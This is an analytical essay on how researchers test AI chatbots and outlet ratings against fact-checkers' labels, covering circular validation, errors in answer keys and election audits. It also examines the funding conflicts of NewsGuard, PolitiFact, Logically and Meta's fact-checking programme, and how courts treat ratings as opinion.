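DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six verdicts or answer "Not Enough Information". The main comparison used 6,137 claims. All the models are now several generations old, so the study's methods will stay relevant longer than its scores.

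The scores are in macro F1. For a verdict such as "Half True", precision (P) is the share of the model's "Half True" verdicts that match PolitiFact's, and recall (R) is the share of PolitiFact's "Half True" claims that the model labelled the same way:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average over all six verdicts, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. A perfect match with PolitiFact scores 1.

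Without help, the standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models that reason through a problem before answering did little better. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it and rarely cited a page. The researchers also gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, which a program had selected for their similarity to the claim. With nine summaries, GPT-4o reached 0.90.

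This result is much less impressive than it looks, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The nine summaries included the right one 98% of the time, so a model only had to recognise it and copy the verdict. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. The experiment can't show this, because a model given the answer doesn't need to reason.

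Deleting the verdicts would not fix the problem either, because the model that wrote the summaries saw each verdict and was told to focus on the article's main conclusion. The remaining text would still reveal the verdict. A better test would supply the budget figures, transcripts and interviews that PolitiFact's reporters collected, without their conclusions. The F1 score of 0.90 is also suspiciously high by human standards. In Lim's study, the Washington Post's fact-checkers agreed with PolitiFact on only 64% of the statements. Agreement is a different measure from F1, but the result suggests that an independent rater would not match PolitiFact this closely.

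Web search has a milder version of the same problem. GPT-4o with search linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. Finding an existing fact-check is often the best thing a chatbot can do for a user, but it is little evidence of how the chatbot would handle a claim that nobody has checked. DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test breaking news, for which many people most want an answer. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes far more manipulated content, with a wider reach than in earlier conflicts, during the war that began with the US–Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026.

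The low scores, however, are somewhat unfair to the models, because the prompt named the speaker but gave no date. For example, PolitiFact checked Mike Pence's statement that "today" American abortion law is closer to China's and North Korea's than to Western Europe's. The law changed greatly in June 2022, when the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, so the right verdict could depend on the date of the statement, which PolitiFact's reporter knew but an unaided model did not have.

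Abstaining may also have lowered the models' scores. Suppose a model abstains on half of the claims in each verdict category and matches PolitiFact on the rest. If abstentions count as misses, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. A model that guesses instead of abstaining could score higher.

DeVerna and colleagues also report a strong liberal bias in the sources that models with web search cited. Most of these sources had high NewsGuard scores, but Democrats shared them more than Republicans did, even when PolitiFact was excluded. The size of the lean is uncertain because it is measured on Yang's scale, which rates sources by who shares them and whose centre could as reasonably be −0.16 as zero. PolitiFact scores about −0.3, so roughly half of its apparent lean could come from setting the centre at zero.

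### How often Grok agrees with people and other models

Renault and colleagues compared Grok 3 with the professional fact-checkers who rated the study's 188 posts from X. According to Wack and Warren, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%), so by this measure it is about as good as another professional.

An earlier version of the study, *@Grok Is This True?*, had less favorable results for the AI models. On 100 posts, Grok's replies on X agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Grok did better when the researchers used its API, the interface for software developers. The later figure may therefore reflect the underlying model more than the replies X users saw.

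Raters with equal agreement rates can also make quite different mistakes. Suppose two professionals disagree on 40 of 100 posts, but only by one grade, such as "Half True" versus "Mostly True". A model also disagrees with each of them on 40 posts, and ten of those are true posts that it calls false. The model would mislead more people, even though the agreement rates are identical.

Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other false. Wack and Warren found much higher agreement in a sample from 2026, with Perplexity matching 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. But these figures leave out Grok's mixed verdicts and any claim that Perplexity could not resolve. Of 167 claims that Grok rated mixed, Perplexity judged 100 accurate. The two models seem to have the same trouble as human fact-checkers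 with ratings in the middle of the scale.

The rate of flat contradiction still looks high compared with that of Snopes and PolitiFact, which contradicted each other on about one in 700 shared claims. The comparison is a little unfair to Grok and Perplexity, because the two newsrooms chose claims they could settle and Lee's team checked by hand for explanations other than error. Someone should check the Grok and Perplexity contradictions the same way before treating them all as errors.

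Most of the posts that people ask Grok about have no visible Community Note. Wack and Warren found that only 3.3% had one, and *Asking Grok* (2026) found little overlap between the two systems. Grok may also be displacing Community Notes volunteers. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou in which requests for notes, notes written and ratings all fell below their expected trend in the three months after Grok's launch. Zhou and Hou projected that trend from only three months of earlier data, so the result is suggestive at best.

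### Testing a model on ratings it already knows

AI models can rate whole outlets as well as single claims, and researchers often test those ratings against Media Bias/Fact Check's. This risks *circular validation*, which is testing a rater against labels it learned from, received or helped to produce. DeVerna's summaries are a fairly obvious case, since the models received the labels in the prompt. The circularity is harder to notice in outlet ratings, because a model may have learned the labels during training.

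If Media Bias/Fact Check rates 20 of 100 outlets wrongly, a model that has memorised its ratings will score 100% against them, while a model that investigates every outlet and rates them all correctly will score 80%. A buyer might then mistake the first model's perfect score for independent confirmation of Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, when the model has only repeated them.

Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, asked GPT-3.5 a series of 18 questions about each outlet, such as its stance on gun control, and trained a program to turn the answers into a rating for factual reporting. The ratings matched Media Bias/Fact Check's 80.6% of the time, compared with 57.1% for always guessing the most common rating. To rate political lean, they gave GPT-3.5 Media Bias/Fact Check's definitions of left and right in 16 policy areas and told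 it to treat its training data as evidence. That data may well include Media Bias/Fact Check's published reviews, so the results can't show how much the model's answers drew on those reviews rather than on information about the outlets' journalism.

New outlets help test whether a model relies on reputation, because it can't have read about an outlet that did not exist when it was trained. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, assembled 300 outlets, 30 of which launched after the release of the models they tested. A version of Mujahid's method got 84.9% of the factuality ratings right, but most of its errors were among the 30 new outlets, as we would expect if it depended on reputations. The method is therefore weakest where buyers would need it most, since established outlets already have human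 ratings.

Eldifrawi and colleagues' own method hides the outlet's name. The AI model Llama 3.3 reads the articles, compares them with evidence from a Google search, and looks for bias, propaganda and misleading headlines. A simple program then turns the results into a rating, giving more weight to recent articles. The method's factuality ratings matched Media Bias/Fact Check's 95% of the time.

Hiding the outlet's name is an improvement, and in a check on 60 outlets, Llama could not identify them from the text. But this removes only part of the circularity, because a Google search might find a published fact-check of the same article, and the final program learned its rules from Media Bias/Fact Check's labels. The method therefore shows that software can apply that site's standards to unfamiliar outlets, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the standards are right.

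A newspaper's name can greatly affect whether an AI model judges it credible. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed models screenshots of identical articles under different newspaper mastheads and asked whether each was "a credible, trustworthy news source". For one model, the average result corresponds to a 99.8% probability of "Yes" rather than "No" with the New York Times masthead and 1% with the National Enquirer's. When the researchers rewrote the articles to include warning signs of poor sourcing, a respected masthead was still enough for a "Yes" on average.

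Some of this is sensible, since the question was about the source and the New York Times is a more reliable source than the National Enquirer. Liao and Cao accept that most of the model's preference is warranted. But a model that relies on the outlet's name will be slow to detect a bad article in a good newspaper, a problem that outlet scores already have. Liao and Cao also report a correlation of 0.88 between the model's ranking and Media Bias/Fact Check's, and call the latter independent. With only eight outlets, however, the plausible range is 0.26 to 1.00, and this model too may have learned from the reviews.

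Using more models doesn't necessarily make ratings more reliable. Eldifrawi and colleagues cite an experiment in which Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer asked nine models to rate outlets by name. The models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with each other but only 0.50 with those of human experts. Models trained on much the same web pages are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

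Community Notes could develop the same problem. Renault and colleagues compared the chatbots' judgments with displayed notes as well as with professionals' judgments. Using the notes this way is reasonable while people write them, but AI accounts now write a growing share. A future study could find that Grok agrees with Community Notes partly because a similar model wrote them.

### Errors in the answer key

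A test with no copying at all can still go wrong if some of its labels are mistaken. Suppose every claim in a benchmark is either true or false, a model judges a share *a* of the claims correctly, and a share *e* of the labels are wrong. If the model's mistakes have nothing to do with the labels' mistakes:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time will score 86%, and one that is right 85% of the time will score 78%. The gap between them shrinks from ten points to eight. A flawless model scores only 90%, so any model that consistently scores higher must be reproducing some of the wrong labels, most likely because it learned from the same source. As models improve, errors in the benchmark matter more, and at the top of the ranking the test can start to place a less accurate model above a more accurate one.

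Researchers can build such errors into a dataset without misjudging any claim, for example by giving every article its publisher's label. Old verdicts can also go out of date. When fact-checkers reasonably disagree, as they do over many "Half True" claims, a model can be marked wrong for matching the Post's verdict instead of PolitiFact's, even though neither fact-checker made a mistake.

### Auditing chatbots with false claims

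NewsGuard also audits chatbots. It takes false claims from its own database and presents each one to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. Analysts then record whether the chatbot repeated the claim, debunked it or declined to answer.

A chatbot's overall failure rate depends heavily on the mix of prompts used to test it. If it repeats false claims in 5% of answers to neutral questions, 15% of answers to leading questions and 55% of answers to would-be propagandists, a test with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 25%. That figure is a fair warning about how propagandists could use the chatbot, but someone who asks a neutral question faces a 5% risk.

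An audit that uses only false claims also can't detect excessive scepticism. A chatbot that called everything false would get a perfect score. This matters because, judging by Grok's verdicts, people often ask about claims that are true. Adding an equal number of surprising but true claims would easily fix this. The choice of claims also creates a problem of circular validation, because NewsGuard licenses its data to AI companies, and a chatbot that had the list of false claims would do well on the audit.

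### An election test and the developer interface

False claims may not be the main danger for voters. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies extremism and disinformation. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions about voting and five leading questions built on disputed claims about topics such as noncitizen voting. They asked each chatbot every question in English and Spanish and collected 2,400 answers.

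The chatbots refuted most of the disputed claims, and none affirmed more than 4%. They did worse on the ordinary questions, and an audit based on famous falsehoods would have missed most of these problems. In English, 6% of the answers were inaccurate, 6% were outdated and 16% were incomplete or unclear. Meta's chatbot gave the wrong date for Election Day twice. The share of accurate and complete answers was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish.

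The headline figure depends on what counts as a failure. De la Fuente and colleagues say that 29% of English answers were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, but that only the 12% that were inaccurate or outdated had the potential to "meaningfully mislead". An incomplete answer that leaves out a deadline could still keep somebody from voting. The ten states were chosen partly for recent changes and disputes over their election rules, so the rates may be lower elsewhere.

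The researchers used the API for five of the six chatbots and Meta's consumer product for the other. One objection is that an API may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards that a company adds to its own app, so a voter who uses the app might get a better answer. De la Fuente and colleagues concede this, and AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that has run similar tests, also warned that API access does not allow fully realistic investigations.

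There are reasonable defenses of testing chatbots through their APIs. The researchers switched on web search and used the models that each company offers free to consumers. Other companies also build products on these APIs, so their customers may get answers without the consumer chatbots' safeguards. When testers found serious errors in chatbots' election answers in 2024, a Meta spokesman said developers using its model should read a guide to responsible use, but he was not sure whether the guide mentioned elections, according to a report carried by Fortune (2024). Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often through its API than on X, so testing through an API does not always make a chatbot look worse.

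None of this shows how large the difference is for a particular chatbot. Measuring it would require putting the same questions to the app and the API on the same day, several times each, and having graders compare the answers without knowing which is which. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a test of consumer products, with 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI in early 2026, but the test used different questions, so it can't be used to measure the difference.

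Asking each question more than once would also make the ranking more reliable. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once, and each chatbot gave 150 English answers to the ordinary questions. GPT-5.5's 89% is clearly better than the 64% of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. But Grok, at 66%, is only about three answers ahead of Sonnet, and a second run could easily reverse their order.

In another election test, the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% of these answers contained at least one factual error. More than half had no factual error but failed anyway, presumably because the graders objected to their balance or sources. Those criteria are legitimate,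 but applying them takes more judgment than checking a registration deadline.

Even the 36% is hard to compare with the 12% in the other study, because longer answers have more chances to go wrong. If an answer contains 20 factual statements and each has a 2% chance of being false, about a third of such answers will contain an error. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic replied it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data, which is a reasonable request to make of any rater. De la Fuente and colleagues share their answers and grades with researchers who ask.

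### When a developer's model grades for political bias

AI developers also test their own chatbots for political bias. In late 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both published such tests, and both used a model as the grader. Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay opposing it. The grader judges whether the chatbot engaged equally well with both. OpenAI's test uses questions about the same topic with wordings that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and the grader checks each answer for faults such as personal political opinions or one-sided coverage.

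The two tests can give the same chatbot different results. If it answers a slanted question from each side with equally one-sided enthusiasm, it could do well on Anthropic's measure because it treats both sides alike, but OpenAI's grader should mark down both answers.

The choice of test questions matters here too. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues. About 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. A test made up of such requests would cover about one in 575 political conversations. A slant in answers about rent control or immigration would probably reach many more people than a slant in voting advice.

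Whether a model grades well enough depends on the task. Wack and Warren had Claude sort Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined, and two people coded a random sample of 100 for comparison. Where Claude and a human coder both chose true or false, they agreed at least 96% of the time. Across all four categories, Claude and a human agreed on 74% of answers, compared with 84% for the two humans, mainly because Claude chose "mixed" more often. De la Fuente and colleagues used a model to grade the answers to their leading questions and found it 92% to 100% accurate, but they manually checked only 5% of the 600 answers (about 30).

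Political slant seems to be harder for AI models to judge. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5 with three researchers who had labelled news posts about Israel and Palestine as unbiased, biased against Israel or biased against Palestine. Before discussing their differences, the researchers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.65 to 0.68. GPT-5 agreed with their final labels at a kappa of 0.338. The models in the study tended to react to negative words about one side and to confuse a quoted speaker's opinion with the author's.

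The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-5, because the researchers had written guidelines and weekly meetings, and the model did much better once it had definitions of the labels. Its judgments therefore depend on how bias is defined, and in a developer's own test, the developer chooses the definition. If the grader and the chatbot come from the same company, they may also share a slant, and the grader would then rate answers with that slant as neutral. Using graders from several companies would help only with slants that the companies don't share. A politically balanced panel of people could grade a sample of the same answers to check whether they agree with the model about what is neutral.

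Even a perfect score for even-handedness would not show that a chatbot's answers are true. For example, one party might claim that unemployment has risen and the other that it has fallen, when the official figures show a rise. A chatbot that treats both claims with equal respect would be rated unbiased on the test, even though it is wrong about unemployment.

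## Who pays for the ratings

A developer that grades its own chatbot has an obvious stake in the result, but outside raters also depend on people who would like certain answers. A rater has a conflict of interest if somebody who pays it would gain from a particular kind of error, and this can be true even if all its ratings are fair. To prove bias, a critic has to show that the ratings themselves are skewed, for example that a rater's business partners score higher than similar outlets. The critic may also have money at stake, which is a reason to check the accusation carefully but not to dismiss it.

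### Readers and advertisers

Readers' subscriptions create the weakest conflict of interest. NewsGuard (2026) charges $4.95 a month for its browser extension, so it has little financial reason to please any single subscriber. A rater could still lose money by marking down newspapers its subscribers trust, especially if most of them support the same party. Most complaints about NewsGuard, however, concern its larger customers.

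Advertisers would rather a rating wrongly flag a reliable site than miss a hoax site. If an advertisement on a hoax site does $1,000 of damage to a brand, and skipping a reliable site costs $10 in lost sales, the advertiser should skip any site with more than about a 1% chance of being a hoax. That makes sense for an advertiser with thousands of other sites to choose from, but it is harsh on a small newspaper. Competition should limit this caution, because an agency that skips too many reliable sites wastes its clients' money and may lose those clients to a rival.

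The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that large advertising agencies had removed this check. According to Columbia Gorge News, the FTC said that from 2018 the agencies shared a "brand safety floor" that relied on NewsGuard, the Global Disinformation Index and similar groups to identify misinformation. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker reported that several agencies have since settled and agreed to restrict their use of such ratings unless an advertiser asks for them. The Index seems to suit a nervous advertiser better than NewsGuard does, because it was stricter in Pratelli and Petrocchi's comparison. But its strictness may come from its rubric, and the comparison can't show that advertisers' money influenced it.

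NewsGuard's pricing creates some pressure in the other direction. Besides a list of sites to avoid, it sells a list of approved sites that score at least 60. Customers pay either a flat fee or a price per thousand advertisements, according to AdExchanger's *NewsGuard's Whitelist Of Ukrainian Publishers Aims To Combat Wartime Misinformation*. When customers pay per thousand, NewsGuard should earn more as more advertising runs on approved sites, which gives it a reason to approve popular outlets. It still failed Fox News in 2022, so this incentive did not decide that case. Fox News was back above the cut-off by November 2024, when Crovitz (2024) named it in *NewsGuard Statement* as one of the conservative brands that gain advertising from NewsGuard's products.

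Crovitz also pointed out that NewsGuard's list of approved sites for advertisers has more conservative sites than liberal ones. This is a fair answer to the charge that NewsGuard steers all advertising away from conservatives. But the count doesn't show whether the scores are biased, because it also depends on how many sites of each kind NewsGuard has rated.

### Investors

In 2018 the French advertising group Publicis led a $6 million investment in NewsGuard, according to O'Dwyer's *Publicis Groupe Antes Up to Combat Fake News* (2018). Publicis later gave its clients access to the company's lists of sites to use and avoid, and its health agency helped launch a version of NewsGuard's browser extension for medical websites.

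The journalist Lee Fang objected to this arrangement in *NewsGuard's For-Profit Censorship*, pointing out that Publicis also represents the drug company Pfizer and that some outlets that questioned Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine have received low scores. Pfizer would presumably like its critics to score badly, so the conflict of interest is real. The low scores are weak evidence of bias, though, because an outlet that publishes false claims about vaccines would lose points under NewsGuard's criteria whoever owned the company. A better test would check whether NewsGuard penalises outlets that exaggerate a vaccine's benefits as well as outlets that exaggerate its harms.

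Publicis does not appear on NewsGuard's current list of outside investors. Foundation for Freedom Online's *How Big Pharma's Favorite Ad Agency Helped Create NewsGuard* reports that a Publicis executive, Steve King, sat on NewsGuard's five-member board until at least early November 2024. It also identifies Thomas Glocer, still listed as an individual investor, as a Publicis director. The foundation campaigns against NewsGuard, so its account needs some care. NewsGuard's list ranks investors by the size of their stakes, with the charitable Knight Foundation eighth, but gives no percentages. NewsGuard also names its types of customer, from browsers to hospital systems, but does not say how much each type pays.

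NewsGuard says that Brill and Crovitz hold the governing rights and control the ratings, and that outside investors play no part in them. This is a reasonable safeguard against investors, but it leaves editorial control with two people who also have to sell the product. The company bars analysts from rating any outlet with which they have a conflict of interest, according to NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings*. That rule works well for an analyst whose sister edits a newspaper, but less well for the chief executives, who review every label and have an interest in every contract.

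Ad Fontes Media also has investors from the advertising business, including a co-founder of IAS, a company that checks where advertisements appear (AdExchanger, *Ad Fontes Raises $4.2 Million To Confront Misinformation And Bias In Media*). Otero told AdExchanger that marketers wanted to know whether their worries about advertising beside news were "overblown". A company that sells such reassurance has a reason to find news sites safe, so its conflict of interest may favour lenient ratings.

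### Meta's money and what replaced it

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, paid outside organisations to check posts on its platforms. Nearly 160 projects took part in the programme in early 2025, about a third of all active fact-checkers, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025). In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States, but it has continued elsewhere.

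It is unclear which kind of error Meta would have preferred fact-checkers to make. False posts embarrass the company, but they can also keep people on its platforms, and a verdict against a powerful politician can bring trouble from regulators. The main safeguard was that fact-checkers controlled their own verdicts. They did not control the label that users saw, and Meta could soften the consequences of a verdict without asking them to change it.

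Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the change by calling fact-checkers "too politically biased", BusinessCloud reported. If he meant it, Meta had been paying for verdicts it disliked, which is mild evidence that paying fact-checkers did not make them agree with Meta. But Trump was about to return to the White House, and Meta had political reasons to criticise fact-checkers whatever it thought of their work.

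The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) has the best figures on the financial damage. The network, part of Poynter, surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries. Meta's average share of their revenue fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025. These averages are probably too high for the field as a whole, because the 2025 averages for all 11 types of revenue add up to 128%. Each average probably leaves out organisations that entered nothing for that type.

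A follow-up question about Meta's programme gives a more reliable figure. Of the 85 organisations that answered it, 32 got more than half of their revenue from Meta. Across the whole survey, 45.3% of organisations lost revenue in 2025 and 38.3% cut full-time staff.

Most fact-checking projects nevertheless survived. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted more than 30 that stopped in 2025 and ten that started. In the United States, where Meta's programme ended, the number of projects fell only from 65 to 61.

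Meta's money may have affected which claims fact-checkers chose to check more than the verdicts they reached. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of organisations that mostly checked non-political online falsehoods fell from 31.4% to 24.1%, while the share that mostly checked political content rose from 11% to 19%. We would expect this if Meta had been paying for checks of viral posts and some of that money disappeared. However, the two surveys behind these figures did not cover exactly the same organisations, and an eventful political year could have had a similar effect.

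PolitiFact set up a research division for businesses after losing Meta's funding. In its INMA award entry, *Everyone Needs a Fact-Checker* (2026), it called the loss an "existential threat" to its newsroom of about 20 fact-checkers. A single contract with "a major technology company" now largely replaces that funding. PolitiFact's researchers check the company's marketing every day, particularly for AI products. PolitiFact ended 2025 with nearly $3 million in revenue.

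A company that pays PolitiFact to check its advertisements wants errors caught before the public sees them, so its interests partly match PolitiFact's. Their interests conflict if PolitiFact's journalists later look into a claim the company has made about its AI, because PolitiFact could lose its largest new contract over a harsh verdict. The research division has its own policies and operates separately from the newsroom, which is a sensible precaution. Naming the client would be a better one, because readers could then compare PolitiFact's verdicts on that company with its verdicts on competitors.

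Grants have overtaken Meta as the largest source of revenue in the network's survey, with an average share of 46.2%. Foundations usually care about particular subjects, so their money is most likely to affect what gets checked. Meta also gave the network a $1 million grant for work on climate misinformation, according to Fox News' *Meta fact-checkers set to lose revenue, may shut down after Zuckerberg's pivot*. The share of organisations covering climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5% in 2025, but coverage of every other topic fell too, so the drop can't be blamed on any one funder.

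The network requires its members to disclose who funds them, which helps outsiders look for such effects. It also provides funding. More than half of the organisations in its survey had received its support, and it gave PolitiFact, which Poynter also owns, the seed money for the new research division.

### Governments as customers

The British company Logically lost its platform contracts too, and turned to governments and businesses. Lyric Jain founded it in 2017 to fight false news with AI and human fact-checkers. It raised just under £30 million, according to UKTN's *AI fact-checker Logically sold off in administration deal* (2025), and by 2021 it was checking posts for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. After Meta and TikTok ended their contracts, the company went into administration, an insolvency procedure. The Gazette's *Appointment of Administrators* (2025) gives the date as 27 June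 2025.

The administrators sold the main assets to Kreatur, a company run by Ashwin Kumaraswamy, a former director of Logically and one of its early investors. BusinessCloud reported that the deal saved more than 50 jobs. Logically's fact-checking arm in Ireland, Logically Facts, stopped publishing. A source told the Times of India that checking posts for platforms had never been an attractive business, and that Logically was already winding it down to focus on corporate and government customers. That may be true, but people connected with an insolvent company have a reason to describe lost contracts as a change of strategy.

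A government that pays for monitoring would probably like its supplier to treat criticism of ministers as misinformation. By 2025 Logically was offering governments and companies help with "online narrative risks", a phrase that covers true stories as well as false ones. An accurate report of a scandal can be a greater risk to a minister than an absurd rumour. A firm that sells this service and also publishes fact-checking verdicts therefore has a serious conflict of interest, although that doesn't show that Logically Facts ever changed a verdict to suit a client.

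NewsGuard has also received government money. The House Oversight Committee (2024) sought full disclosure of its government relationships, citing the Defense Department's Defense Innovation Unit. Foundation for Freedom Online puts the Defense Department contract at $750,000. Crovitz told AdExchanger that the department was a client for NewsGuard's catalogue of false claims, which the company runs separately from its ratings of news outlets.

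The Defense Department would presumably like hostile states' media to score badly. NewsGuard gives TASS, the Russian state news agency, only 15 points, but it gives China Daily 44.5. If the contract was meant to lower the scores of America's adversaries, it worked poorly with China Daily. The department might also like NewsGuard to be too lenient with outlets that repeat the American government's own false claims, but these two scores don't measure that.

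Governments can also put pressure on a rater's income without being customers. NewsGuard said in its lawsuit that the legal costs of an FTC investigation equaled nearly 30% of its revenue from brand-safety services. It also lost a long-standing client, which cited "recent developments" that called for more caution. Republican officials had accused NewsGuard of bias against conservatives, so raising some conservative outlets' scores would have been the obvious way to placate them. Newsmax, at least, had the same score in June 2026 as in November 2024, 20 points.

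The dispute also shows a risk of transparency. Readers could judge NewsGuard's conflicts of interest better if it published a full list of customers. But when the FTC demanded such a list, NewsGuard objected because it feared officials would then pressure the customers, and it had some reason to worry after losing a client. An independent auditor could partly solve this problem by seeing the list and reporting whether any customer, or any company a customer owns, has received unusual treatment.

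### Selling to AI companies and grading them

NewsGuard has licensed its scores and its catalogue of false claims to AI companies since February 2023. When NewsGuard (2023) announced the product, it reported that ChatGPT had produced false claims in response to 80 of 100 prompts from the catalogue. Five months later, NewsGuard (2023) offered AI companies confidential audits for "nominal fees", which it would deduct from the price of any licence they bought afterwards.

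An AI company wants its chatbot to pass NewsGuard's tests. NewsGuard has mixed interests, because a bad result helps it sell licences, while a good result for an existing customer suggests that the licence works. Microsoft was a customer, and in July 2023 NewsGuard (2023) quoted Brill as saying that Microsoft's Bing Chat had shown that training with this kind of data worked. The next year NewsGuard tested chatbots from ten companies, including Microsoft, on Russian disinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 181 of 570 answers, 29 of them with a disclaimer, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*.

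In June 2026 NewsGuard began competing with the chatbot companies it grades. Its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, costs $6 a month and answers questions about the news using only sources that NewsGuard rates as reliable. Stelter's *This chatbot wants to solve AI's news problem* quotes Crovitz as saying that rival chatbots' failure to deal with foreign disinformation was "one of the reasons that we saw an opening in the market". NewsGuard can therefore gain customers when its audits make other chatbots look bad.

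NewsGuard advertised its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, with the higher of two error rates it has published for competing chatbots. In May 2026 it reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 28.79% of the time. Six weeks later, when it announced NewsGuard AI, it gave a figure of 35% for 11 models (NewsGuard, 2026). If the results for the first ten had not changed, the eleventh would have had to repeat false claims about 97% of the time to raise the average that far. The two figures probably come from different periods or prompts, and both may be correct.

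There is still no proof that NewsGuard has graded any chatbot unfairly. Researchers could check for favouritism by comparing companies' audit results before and after they bought a licence, using other companies' results over the same period as a control. If NewsGuard AI is compared with its rivals, another organisation should choose the false claims used in the test, because NewsGuard AI already has access to NewsGuard's catalogue of 64,000.

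Only about four of the organisations (2.9%) in the International Fact-Checking Network's survey had a formal agreement with an AI company in 2025. Most of the organisations surveyed let AI companies' software collect their articles anyway.

### When the rated outlets are business partners

Charging the outlets being rated creates the most direct conflict of interest, because an outlet always prefers a higher score. Credit-rating agencies have the same problem when the borrower pays. NewsGuard does not charge outlets for ratings, and Crovitz told AdExchanger in 2023 that taking any payment from publishers would be an "obvious conflict of interest".

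NewsGuard's chatbot, NewsGuard AI, makes this rule harder to apply. The company promises half of the chatbot's revenue to the publishers whose work it cites, and the chatbot can cite only outlets with a high enough score. Some publishers are also marketing partners, which recommend the chatbot to their readers and get half of the revenue from subscribers they bring in. The early partners include The Atlantic, Reason and Snopes.

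NewsGuard pays the publishers, so the arrangement doesn't break Crovitz's rule if we read it literally. But a marketing partner is valuable to NewsGuard. If a magazine brings in 5,000 subscribers at the discounted price of about $4 a month, they pay $240,000 a year, and NewsGuard keeps $120,000 before other costs after giving the magazine its half. If the magazine's score then fell below the cut-off, the chatbot could no longer cite it and the partnership would be awkward to continue. NewsGuard would therefore have a financial reason to give the magazine a passing score.

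The arrangement benefits publishers by paying them for work that other chatbots often use for free. It is too new for there to be much evidence of whether it affects scores. NewsGuard could make that evidence easy to collect by marking partners on their Nutrition Labels and publishing their old scores. Researchers could then check whether partners gain more points, or lose fewer, than similar non-partner outlets.

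### What the accusers stand to gain

Newsmax has campaigned against NewsGuard since 2022. It competes for advertisers with conservative outlets that have higher NewsGuard scores, and it would be better placed against them if advertisers stopped using the scores. NewsGuard argues that this explains the campaign, but that is a litigant's guess about its opponent's motives, and Newsmax may also sincerely believe that its rating is unfair.

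Knowing that Newsmax wants advertisers doesn't help anyone tell which accusations against NewsGuard are true, so each one has to be checked. Carr falsely claimed in a 2024 letter, which cited Newsmax, that NewsGuard rated Chinese state media as credible. Crovitz replied that it rated no Chinese state outlet as credible, and China Daily's 44.5 is a failing score. But critics are right that right-leaning outlets score lower on average.

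An accuser's funding of other groups matters more when it makes one complaint look like several. In 2025 Newsmax urged the FTC to stop the advertising group Omnicom from using biased rating organisations, and two conservative groups sent a letter making a similar request. NewsGuard says that Newsmax supports both groups and that their letter did not mention this. If that is right, the two requests are not independent, just as two ratings that rely on the same fact-check are not.

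## What courts and regulators have done

A news outlet that thinks its rating is unfair can sue the rater, but an American court will probably dismiss the case without deciding whether the rating is right. To win a defamation suit, the outlet has to prove that the rater published a false statement of fact, not just an opinion. Under the Supreme Court's 1990 decision in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal*, a rater can still be liable for a statement labeled "in my opinion" if it implies something that evidence could disprove. An outlet that is a public figure must also prove that the rater knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility.

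### Why courts treat ratings as opinion

Consortium News, a left-leaning website with a low NewsGuard score, sued NewsGuard in 2023 for defamation and for violating the First Amendment. A federal court in New York dismissed the suit in March 2025. NewsGuard, which cites the ruling in its lawsuit against the FTC, says the court held that the ratings were protected editorial opinion and compared them to a newspaper's editorial section.

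The reasoning is clearest for the score, because NewsGuard chose the weights and no fact about Consortium News could prove that effective corrections deserve 10 points instead of 12.5. Many of the pass-fail judgments behind the score also depend on words such as "responsibly" and "significant", which reasonable people apply differently.

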